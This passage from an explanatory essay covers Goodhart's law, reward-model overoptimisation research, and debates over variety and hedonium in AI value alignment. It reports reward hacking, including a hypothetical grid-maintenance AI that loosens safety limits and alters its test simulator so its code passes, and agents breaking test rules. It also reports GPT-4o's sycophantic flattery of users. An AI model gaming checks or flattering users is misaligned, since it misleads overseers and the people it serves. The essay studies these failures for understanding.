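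Neth objects that this method requires people to measure every attribute and how much each one matters, and that if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping as soon as things seem to be getting worse and then trying to find a better proxy. People would then have to measure only whether the world was improving, but they would still need an AI that let them stop it, and they would have to notice the decline before it became irreversible. Hibbard's plan for a machine that never stops learning depended on the same conditions.

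### Why a proxy and its target separate at the extremes

A proxy can fail even when nothing competes for resources. Suppose a program marks essays whose true quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. It reports the quality exactly, except that it gives one essay in a million, chosen at random, a bonus of up to a million points. The top scorer out of ten essays will have a quality of about 9 on average. Out of 100 million essays, around 100 will have received a bonus, and the top scorer will be the one with the largest. Its quality will be about 5 on average, no better than an essay picked at random. The program is equally accurate in both cases, but the larger search is more likely to include its rare mistakes.

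Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied this effect mathematically. They write the proxy $M$ as the true goal $G$ plus an error $\xi$:

$$M = G + \xi$$

They then ask what happens to $G$ on average among the cases where $M$ is above some threshold, as the threshold rises.

If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising with the proxy. For example, if the two are independent and the goal has twice the variance of the error, about two thirds of a very high score will come from the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. The very highest scorers are all very good, though the proxy is almost useless for telling which of them is best.

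The result is worse if the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than in a bell curve. An extremely high score is then almost always due to an extreme error. Earlier work showed that if such an error is independent of the goal, and the goal itself has no heavy tail, more optimisation eventually brings no further benefit. The essays are a simple version of this case.

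Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption of independence and found a case in which optimisation does harm. The largest errors in their example tend to occur where the goal is lowest, as if the marking program gave its bonuses mainly to nonsense. The average value of the goal then falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. With one choice of settings, raising the threshold tenfold reduces that average to about a hundredth. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same progression from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's.

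These results explain why good performance in ordinary cases is weak evidence about extreme ones. Nobody knows how the errors in an AI's model of human values are distributed, so the results don't establish which situation we are in. The fragility thesis in effect assumes that the errors have heavy tails or are worst where value is low. The smiley-face example has both features. Almost nothing in the world today is a microscopic smiley, but an AI's score for a galaxy full of them would be enormously wrong, and the galaxy would contain nothing of value.

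### How much information a safe goal would need

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, connect fragility to complexity by calculating how many bits of information about people's preferences an AI's goal must contain to be safe. They compare an untrained robot that acts at random, and will probably fall over and lie on the floor, with a superintelligent robot that skillfully pursues a random goal, and will rearrange the world into something people would hate. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value is below a chosen threshold between the values of these two outcomes.

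Their theorem gives a minimum for the number of bits $I$:

$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\left(v \log_2 \frac{v}{q} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right)$$

In a simplified version where every outcome is either safe or unsafe, $v$ is the minimum chance of a safe outcome that the designers will accept, and $q$ is the chance of one if the AI pursues a random goal. $p$ is the chance that a capable AI could bring about any one outcome if it tried. If $v$ is 50 per cent and $q$ is 1 per cent, the part in brackets is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a thousand, the designers must supply at least 2,300 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, they must supply at least 2.3 billion, which is more than the upper end of Yudkowsky's guess.

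The requirement is so large because of the division by $p$. The designers have to list many safe outcomes, because the AI may be unable to bring about any given one. The less likely each outcome is to be achievable, the longer the list has to be.

This calculation assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which isn't true of real preferences. Somebody who doesn't want their house to burn down on a Monday probably doesn't want it to burn down on a Tuesday either. Marklund and colleagues recognise the problem and extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that all have the same value. They argue that the number of bits would still be huge, but they assume that all the outcomes in a group are achievable in the same circumstances. This seems wrong for the groups that people care about. "The lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" covers an immense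 number of detailed histories, and some of them are achievable in almost any circumstances. If $p$ is close to 1, the theorem requires only two or three bits. The very large numbers therefore depend on an AI being unable to generalise as people do, and *Magical Categories* left the same assumption unsupported when it counted all the possible rules for sorting pictures.

Their example of how skill makes a bad goal dangerous is more convincing than the numbers. A company uses an AI to maintain the software for an electricity grid, and rewards it for reducing the number of power cuts and for passing simulated safety tests. Most of the power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The AI loosens the limits and changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The company now has fewer small power cuts but a serious risk of a catastrophic one.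 An AI that made random changes would have done little damage, because it would have struggled to write anything the company's engineers would accept.

The theorem applies only to goals that score outcomes. It doesn't cover an AI trained to imitate humans, because that training scores actions. Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It concerns an AI that is penalised for moving too far from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment. If some of those policies are in fact better than others, then however tightly the information in the goal is limited, some goal within that limit lets the AI do better than those policies at some strength of optimisation. The proof doesn't show how to find that strength in advance.

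## What happens when trained AI systems are optimised for a proxy

Researchers have run experiments to find how strongly to optimise language models for a proxy. The usual proxy is a *reward model*, a neural network that scores answers to questions. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the reward model to predict their choices. They then optimise the language model for high scores. This is fairly close to Hibbard's 2001 proposal, but it uses choices between answers instead of happy faces.

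### Where the true score turns down

Measuring the true target would require people to judge an enormous number of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and they treated its scores as the truth. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. Then they optimised a language model against each of these proxies and recorded how the gold score changed.

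They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy selects the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both, they measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence*, which shows how far the probabilities of different answers have moved:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

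Here $Q(x)$ is the probability of answer $x$ before optimisation and $P(x)$ is its probability afterwards. Best-of-n sampling gives a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000.

As the proxy score climbed, the gold score rose at first and later fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

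$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

By that formula, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, which can take a very large number of sampled answers to reach. If the gold score peaks when the proxy chooses from 150 answers, choosing from 60,000 would still keep about two thirds of the peak gain, and the proxy's choice would become worse than a random answer only beyond about 26 million. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point than sampling can.

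Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They compare this to the theorem on omitted attributes, and write that the loss would be unbounded in the limit. That limit is an extrapolation from formulas that have no lowest value. The experiments measured only the loss of some or all of an earlier gain.

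Gao and colleagues also report two more encouraging results. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. And a language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. This suggests that a more capable system doesn't always exploit a flawed goal more, though the comparison covers only two sizes. Neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that the trends might not hold for a model that could.

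They also estimated the benefit of training a new proxy at intervals, as Hibbard's revised design would have done. If training has $k$ equal stages with a new proxy for each, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the second formula becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}} = d\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$$

With ten stages, optimisation could go ten times as far before the gold score began to fall. The researchers expect this to hold only up to some maximum number of stages, and they did not test this prediction.

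The main weakness of the design is that the gold model isn't a person. The experiments measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model's choices, but people's choices can also depart from what they want. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it. A reward model that predicted those human judgments perfectly would still have rewarded this behaviour.

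### Rare errors and limited data

Developers often add a penalty for KL divergence to keep the language model close to its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping training early. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that it can fail completely if the reward's errors have a heavy tail.

Suppose one answer in a billion from the original model gets a mistaken score of a million. Training could make such answers appear once in 100,000, which would add 10 points to the average score. The KL divergence from the original model would be less than 0.0001, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two answers. The KL penalty would therefore barely increase, and nearly all answers would be exactly as good as before. If the errors instead have light tails and are independent of true quality, weakening the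 penalty makes the answers better and better.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result. In the theorem, the language model ends up with a very high reward but is neither more nor less useful than it was at the start.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the scores roughly followed a bell curve, though the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings with extreme scores. The best one was so improbable that a chat model would need a KL divergence above 13 to produce it 1 per cent of the time, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03 points. These reward models therefore don't seem to make the kind of error the theorem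 depends on. Kwa and colleagues think future ones might, because heavy tails are common in the real world.

A more recent experiment uses a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons, and tested them on 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each. They wanted to know how far a given amount of data lets optimisation go. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the gain in true score $\Delta$ has an upper limit:

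$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Further optimisation can't help much and may do harm once $K$, the KL divergence the developers allow, reaches about $\log(pM)$. Here $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to any one question. The experiments fitted this closely, with the peak gold score following the square root of $\log M$. The pattern held even when random noise reversed a third of the comparisons.

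This growth is extremely slow. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. Collecting more human judgments is therefore an inefficient way to make strong optimisation safe.

But the proof also shows that overoptimisation is avoidable in principle. It uses a proxy that gives each answer its expected true score given all the comparisons, so an answer that nobody has compared with anything gets only an average score. Optimising harder for this proxy never lowers the expected true score, and the gain levels off. Real reward models can go wrong because they sometimes give very high scores to answers they have almost no evidence about. Aouad and colleagues measured how high the true score peaked but not how far it fell afterwards, and their proxies were small by the standards of 2026.

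### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT also went wrong after training on signs of approval, at a time when about 500 million people were using it each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's language model at the time. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

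OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also included several other changes, some meant to make better use of fresh data and of what ChatGPT remembers about each user. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

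The new version did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' response. That response was a poor check for flattery, because it was largely the same kind of approval that the update had rewarded.

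By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat concerns about behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when its metrics were good.

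The episode supports Yudkowsky's old objection that a machine trained on approval may find ways of getting it that its makers did not intend. But it is a mild example. The model still answered questions, the thumbs data were one signal among many, and OpenAI's account does not separate their effect from that of the other changes. The company also noticed the problem within days and could restore the old model, which supports Hibbard's view that people can correct a system as they go along. That correction depended on the model being unable to prevent its own replacement and on the flaw being obvious, and a slightly less flattering version might have stayed in use much longer.

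*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure in ways its designers didn't want. Marklund and colleagues expect fixed goals to lead to catastrophe in far more capable systems, but they acknowledge that most examples in the literature are benign and that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective. Some recent cases have been more serious. In August 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that many AI agents had broken the rules of a test, apparently to find out how it would be scored.

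### Similar answers from different models

If optimising for a proxy tends to produce many copies of one thing, trained language models might show signs of it. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 language models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 is the highest similarity. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the model Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

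Randomly paired answers to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but they are a poor baseline for judging a score of 0.8, because two answers to the same request share a subject and often a format, however original they are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

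Both groups asked models for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two main clusters of answers, in which time is a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6 per cent, along with many other images. Some answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that settled on one, 85 per cent used the river, so these answers varied less than if they had been split evenly between two images. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tested, and rewording the request reliably made the answers more varied.

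Optimisation for a single score could cause this sameness. If river metaphors score even slightly higher than the rest, a maximiser will write nothing else. Some of Jiang and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. They had 25 people judge each of a large set of answers, and found that reward models matched human ratings less well where the raters' tastes differed. But they couldn't establish why different models give similar answers, and suggest that the models may share training data or have learned from one another's output. Neither group collected answers from people for comparison, and people also often compare time to a river. The evidence shows that language models repeat themselves more than one would like, though a user who wants something different can usually ask for it. It doesn't show that optimisation for a proxy is responsible.

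### Long conversations between two copies of a model

A stranger kind of repetition appeared when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and told them to do whatever they liked. The model's system card, a report on testing published in May 2025, covers 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. The copies nearly always began to discuss consciousness, then thanked each other profusely. By the end, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

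Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, and had not trained the model to behave this way. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of automated safety tests, which gave the model a particular task or role. But when the two copies could end their conversation at any time, they usually did so after about seven turns, before reaching this state.

The pattern disappeared in later models. Anthropic repeated the experiment for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, with 200 conversations for each of several models. The ecstatic ending occurred in 32 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. The newer models became repetitive in other ways. Claude Opus 4.6 ended 57 per cent of its conversations by exchanging single emoji, and 55 per cent of conversations between copies of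 Mythos Preview ended with the copies discussing in circles why they couldn't end the conversation.

Feedback between the two copies is a simpler explanation for these conversations than tiling, which they resemble a little. Each copy responds to the tone of the last message, so a slight tendency to answer warmth with more warmth can build up. If every message were 10 per cent more effusive than the one before, the thirtieth would be about 16 times as effusive as the first. This could happen even if neither copy had this result as a goal. Anthropic observed that the models sometimes invented a small task to work on together but dropped it within a few turns, and that their conversations lacked direction without a goal from outside. By contrast, a paperclip maximiser would produce repetitive output because it never stopped pursuing one goal.

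## Boredom, variety and the worth of a repetitive universe

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky draws on a well-studied problem in statistics to argue that an AI would not fill the future with variety unless it had been taught to value variety. People often object that an intelligent mind would eventually tire of making paperclips. Humans certainly would, and their boredom is useful because it pushes them to try things that may be better than what they already do. If every capable mind needs something like boredom, an AI might seek variety without being taught to value it.

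### How much exploring is worthwhile

A diner at a new restaurant can order a dish they know they like or an unfamiliar one that they may hate. *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2013) points out that the best choice depends partly on how often the diner will come back. Discovering a good dish near home could improve many later meals, but in a foreign city they will never visit again, it is no help after the meal is over. Trying options to learn about them is called *exploration*, and using the best option found so far is called *exploitation*.

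Statisticians study the trade-off with an imaginary slot machine that has several arms. Suppose it has two, and each gives a random reward when the learner pulls it. Each arm's rewards follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and one arm's average is 0.1 higher than the other's. The learner makes $T$ pulls and wants the largest total reward. A single reward typically differs from its arm's average by about ten times the gap between the two averages, so a few pulls reveal almost nothing about which arm is better.

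One good method gives each option a score and always chooses the higher one:

$$\text{score} = \bar{x} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the option's average reward so far and $n$ is the number of times the learner has tried it. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as $n$ grows. If $T$ is a million, the bonus is about 0.53 after 100 tries and 0.1 after 2,763. By then it only just makes up for the gap between the two options, so the learner almost stops choosing the worse one. In general, the bonus falls to 0.1 after $200 \ln T$ tries.

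In *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ren and Zhang (2024) prove that a learner using this rule will try the worse option, on average, at most about 3,100 times in a million. An older theorem by Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins implies that any method that works well whatever the options' averages are must, in the long run, try the worse option at least about $200 \ln T$ times in $T$ tries.

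So a good learner spends about 0.28 per cent of a million choices on the worse option. In a trillion choices it tries that option about 5,500 times, or once in every 180 million choices. Making the task a million times longer only doubles the exploring. More options would require more exploring, but with a million inferior options, each worse by 0.1, trying all of them often enough would take only about half a per cent of a trillion choices.

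### Boredom as a means and as an end

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) describes how a paperclip maximiser would handle this trade-off. At first it would put a lot of resources into looking for better ways to collect matter and make clips. At every stage it would repeat the best method it had found. As research yielded less, it would spend less time thinking and more making paperclips. It might hardly need to experiment if it could work out the best method by reasoning.

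Yudkowsky thinks that boredom evolved because it made people explore, and that they now want novelty for its own sake. Human boredom is selective. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, or with changing their beliefs when they see new evidence, but playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* for ever would be dull, even if the colours changed slightly each time. He suggests that people look for novelty between these extremes, in activities that teach them something they have not already learned. He gives the example of a conscious chess program that finds every game fresh until it gains access to its own code and sees that it has always run the same routines.

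The formula for exploring contains nothing like this. A learner that follows it tries an option again only when it might be the best. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who have no taste for novelty and play the most exciting level of their best video game for ever, perhaps while unconscious machines search for a better one. Other aliens might be satisfied by a change in the game's colours. Some might be so easily bored that they would look at one day of one human life and ignore the rest of humanity.

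One early commenter asked whether this was the human idea of boredom or only Yudkowsky's, since many people seem happy to succeed in the same way year after year. Another mentioned people who enjoy bowling, or who have played *Mario Kart* thousands of times. These are good objections to his account of what humans value, though a third commenter replied that such lives still vary much more than a single level of a game. They don't support the view that all intelligent minds must love novelty. If people differ this much, there is even less reason to expect an AI to share the human taste for novelty.

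Animals can also explore well without much sophistication. Reverdy and colleagues cite research in which birds looking for food in an unfamiliar place closely matched the best strategy for a two-option problem. They think the birds probably rely on simple rules of thumb.

### Changing conditions and competition

The calculation assumed that the average rewards never change. In the real world, old information goes out of date, so a learner has to keep checking. In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014), Besbes, Gur and Zeevi measured how much reward a learner loses compared with someone who always knows which option is currently best. With fixed averages, going from a million choices to a trillion roughly doubles the total loss. If the averages can change, even within limits, the worst-case loss grows at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$,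 where $T$ is the number of choices, so the same increase makes it about 10,000 times as large. The loss per choice still falls in both cases. *Non-Stationary Bandits with Auto-Regressive Temporal Dependency* (2022) proves that if the averages keep drifting at random for ever, the loss per choice does not approach zero.

A paperclip maximiser in a changing world would therefore have good reason to stay curious. But exploring in these models means rechecking the same few options to see whether they have changed, rather than seeking novelty for its own sake. The maximiser might also give up a line of research that had stopped producing results, but it would not tire of paperclips.

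Mathematics poses a similar difficulty for Yudkowsky, because there are always more theorems to prove, and some unsolved problem might always help a maximiser make more paperclips. The maximiser would work on a problem only if the likely improvement was worth more than the resources needed to solve it. As its factories approached the limits set by physics, fewer and fewer problems would be worth solving.

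Other critics expect competition to keep minds curious. Parrots, dogs and humans suffer from boredom, while spiders and sea urchins apparently do not. The animals that get bored tend to have larger brains, longer lives and more varied surroundings, so they depend more on learning. If AIs had to compete with one another in a world they were constantly changing, the ones that stopped learning would presumably lose.

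That is a good reason to expect successful AIs to learn, but they might stop once the competition was over, because an AI can put off what it really wants. Suppose two civilisations race to settle distant galaxies. One cares only about spreading, while the other plans to fill its territory with replays of a single experience. The instructions for the replays would add almost nothing to the weight of the second civilisation's spacecraft. If they slowed a spacecraft by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling 10 billion light years. The expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies anyone can reach, so the race would end before such a small handicap mattered.

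Patience would work equally well for a civilisation that wanted to fill its galaxies with varied and happy lives. Competition therefore selects only weakly among terminal values, as long as the competitors can plan that far ahead and copy their goals without errors. Selection would be much stronger if rivals could go on attacking one another indefinitely, because nobody could ever safely turn to anything else.

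### The case for hedonium

It seems that a capable mind could repeat one thing forever without getting bored. Whether that would be bad may depend on what it repeats. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay saw no reason not to "collapse … into orgasmium", at least after preventing other people's suffering. Some utilitarians regard a universe of repeated bliss as the best possible outcome.

*Hedonium* is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The word comes from Carl Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), which calls the equivalent for pain *dolorium*. *Utilitronium* sometimes means the same thing as hedonium, but EA Forum's *Hedonium* notes that it can also cover other things a utilitarian might want to maximise, such as satisfied preferences.

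Shulman's argument concerns quantities. The Earth receives less than a two-billionth of the Sun's light, and the nervous systems of animals use a tiny part of that. A civilisation that spent even a modest share of a galaxy's energy on hedonium would produce so much pleasure that all human and animal life would hardly affect the total. For a hedonistic utilitarian, the value of settling the galaxy would then be roughly

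$$\text{value} \approx H E_h - D E_d$$

where $E_h$ and $E_d$ are the amounts of energy spent on hedonium and dolorium, and $H$ and $D$ are the pleasure and pain that each produces per unit of energy. Shulman expects $H$ and $D$ to be equal. One reader objected that pain is much easier to cause than pleasure, since stimulating a nerve is enough. Shulman replied that evolution arranged this because damage to a body is easy to detect, and that designers of artificial minds would have no need to copy the arrangement. If he is right, even weak benevolence could make the total enormously positive, provided that hardly anyone wanted to make dolorium.

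Shulman's calculation will not persuade anyone who finds hedonium repellent. *Hedonium is AI Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, tries to convince such people that they have misunderstood their own preferences. It compares them to a man called Jack, who has to choose between two piles of money. From a distance he can't see that the smaller pile consists of $100 bills and the larger one of $1 bills, so he picks the larger. He wants value and uses size as a guide to it. The post argues that people similarly mistake variety for something good in itself because monotonous lives are usually unhappy.

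One of the post's examples compares ten seconds on a beach with five seconds on the beach and five at a waterfall, where every second is equally enjoyable. The post suggests that if the mixed trip still sounds better, it is because people imagine a little extra excitement at the change of scene. The example already counts that excitement, so the waterfall must be slightly less enjoyable in other ways. The post then recommends a life spent staring at a blank wall in the greatest possible bliss over an equally long, ordinary and fairly happy middle-class life.

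The beach example illustrates how hard it is to imagine repetition without also imagining boredom, which a mind made of hedonium would never feel. But someone who doesn't care whether the scene changes after five seconds might still care whether the next billion years contain anything else.

The post also offers a more formal argument that the value of experiences simply adds up. It assumes that the goodness of a situation depends only on what is in it, and that a list of everyone's conscious experiences describes a situation completely. It concludes that no interaction between experiences can matter, because any interaction would be something missing from the list. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a complete list also determines how similar the experiences are, just as a list of people's heights determines how much their heights vary. Someone who values variety can therefore accept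 both assumptions and still reject the conclusion.

Some supporters of hedonium would settle for less than the whole universe. *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* suggests a compromise in which utilitronium spreads through the reachable universe but spares a small island of other minds. Whether that is fair depends on what else people want. One reader of *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, wanted a lot of matter for art, culture and diverse conscious beings. The reader was happy for hedonists to convert their own share into hedonium, but not for them to take 99.9999 per cent of everything.

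### Why standard theories favour identical lives

Hedonism recommends endless copies, and the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *The Saturation View* that nearly every prominent theory of how to value populations does too. He published the draft in April 2026, based on joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney.

MacAskill compares two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people with widely different bodies, personalities, interests and achievements lead very good lives. The best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, the same number of people exist, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and has the same life. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, even though Homogeneity has more total welfare, higher average welfare and no inequality.

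Two principles that most theories accept are enough to rank Homogeneity first:

- *Pareto*: if two worlds contain the same people, and one of the worlds is better for somebody and worse for nobody, then that world is better.
- *Anonymity*: if two worlds contain the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Suppose the three people in Variety have welfare levels of 10, 9 and 8. In a third world, Variety\*, the same three people lead their different lives but each has a welfare of 10. By Pareto, Variety\* is better than Variety. Homogeneity also contains three people at 10, so by Anonymity it is exactly as good as Variety\*. Homogeneity must therefore be better than Variety.

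The proof works because Anonymity depends only on the numbers 10, 10 and 10, not on whether they belong to three different lives or three copies of one. Variety also makes no difference in any theory that ranks worlds purely by such numbers. MacAskill calls the result the *monoculture problem*. It has hardly mattered until now, because attempts to force people to live alike have usually made them worse off. If people learn to make digital minds, they could search for the design that produces the most welfare per unit of resources, then copy it as often as resources allowed.

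MacAskill accepts that the preference for Variety might be a mistake. Variety helps people learn and adapt, and it is a sensible precaution when nobody is sure what is valuable. Either fact could explain why people like it even if it had no value of its own. He thinks these facts explain only part of the preference, and offers several reasons.

One reason to value variety is that a universe that endlessly repeats the best moment would leave out a moment of love or insight that is only very slightly worse for the same resources, even if it is more wonderful than anything anyone has yet felt. This seems a tremendous loss to MacAskill. He also thinks most people offered an extremely long life would not spend it reliving their single best experience, even if they were guaranteed never to feel bored. And people already seem to value first instances more than copies. The first person to reach the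 South Pole achieved more than the thousandth, and Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than any replica.

These examples vary in strength. Reaching the South Pole for the first time was harder and more dangerous than later trips, and people admire *David* partly because Michelangelo made it. The choice about one's own life is more persuasive, though some hedonists would choose the repetition. In a follow-up post, MacAskill accepts that several readers simply preferred Homogeneity, and says his theory probably won't move them much.

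### The Saturation View and its nine squares

MacAskill's own theory, the *Saturation View*, places every possible kind of experience on a map, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience adds value at its own place and in a small area around it. Further experiences of the same kind add less and less, and the value there can never exceed a maximum, however many copies exist. The value of a world is the total from its good experiences minus the equivalent total for its bad ones.

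The draft illustrates this with a map of nine squares, arranged three by three. The outer eight are for experiences that are clearly good or bad, and each such experience divides its welfare equally among its own square and every square that touches it, including diagonally. This means four squares for an experience in a corner and six for one in the middle of a side. The central square is for experiences that are barely good or barely bad, which affect no other square. If the total good welfare reaching a square is $x$, its brightness is

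$$\varphi(x) = \frac{x}{x+1}$$

In the draft's worked example, a world contains two red experiences with welfare 3 and 5, a purple one with 6, and a turquoise one with −4. Red is in a corner, so its total of 8 is spread over four squares, with 2 in each. Purple is next to red, in the middle of a side, so its 6 is spread over six squares, with 1 in each, including all four of red's. Four squares now hold 3 and have a brightness of 0.75 each, while two hold 1 and have a brightness of 0.5 each, for a total of $4 \times 0.75 + 2 \times 0.5 = 4$. Turquoise is in another corner and puts 1 unit of suffering into each of four squares, which subtracts $4 \times 0.5 = 2$. The world is worth $4 - 2 = 2$.

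A world with 48 units of welfare and no suffering is worth 5.3 if all the welfare goes to one kind of experience in the middle of a side, since each of six squares then receives 8. It is worth 7.4 if the welfare is divided equally among the eight outer kinds. No quantity of a single kind can bring the value above 6, whereas the value of a varied world can approach 9. Variety matters much less when there is little welfare to distribute. With 0.48 units, the two worlds are worth 0.44 and 0.45, so a world with only one kind of experience would be better if that kind were slightly more efficient.

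The same map lets MacAskill avoid what Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than any given population of people with excellent lives. Barely good experiences can light only the central square, so a world with nothing else would always be worth less than 1.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises MacAskill for fitting the map to moral intuitions that he and his collaborators already hold. He admits much of this in the draft, where he says to treat the map's features "just as mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want" (an axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better). This objection is not fatal, because philosophers often adjust their theories to fit their judgments about cases. But the fact that the theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion is only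 weak evidence for it, because MacAskill added the restriction on barely good experiences partly to avoid that conclusion.

The restriction may not fully achieve it either. A commenter on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill's summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a life could contain every sort of wonderful experience along with almost enough agony to cancel them out. A vast number of such lives, each barely worth living, could fill the whole map. MacAskill's draft accepts a version of this conclusion, which he doesn't find repugnant.

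### Whom variety benefits

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes particular people worse off and nobody better off. Suppose two people on distant planets, who will never hear of each other, are about to have the same marvellous afternoon, and you can give one of them a different, slightly less enjoyable afternoon instead. The universe would become more varied, but that person would lose a little and neither would gain.

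MacAskill replies that strict Pareto also rules out giving nature, art or knowledge any value of their own, since protecting them sometimes makes people worse off without benefiting anyone. He also keeps a weaker principle, that raising people's welfare makes a world better as long as the kinds of experience in it stay the same.

MacAskill's other reply compares people to the moments of a single life. If you choose a varied life over one perfect moment repeated, the person you are next Tuesday might complain of getting a less than perfect moment. The complaint would be misguided, because your life as a whole is better. Utilitarians already think that the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, so he suggests that they could treat all lives as parts of one.

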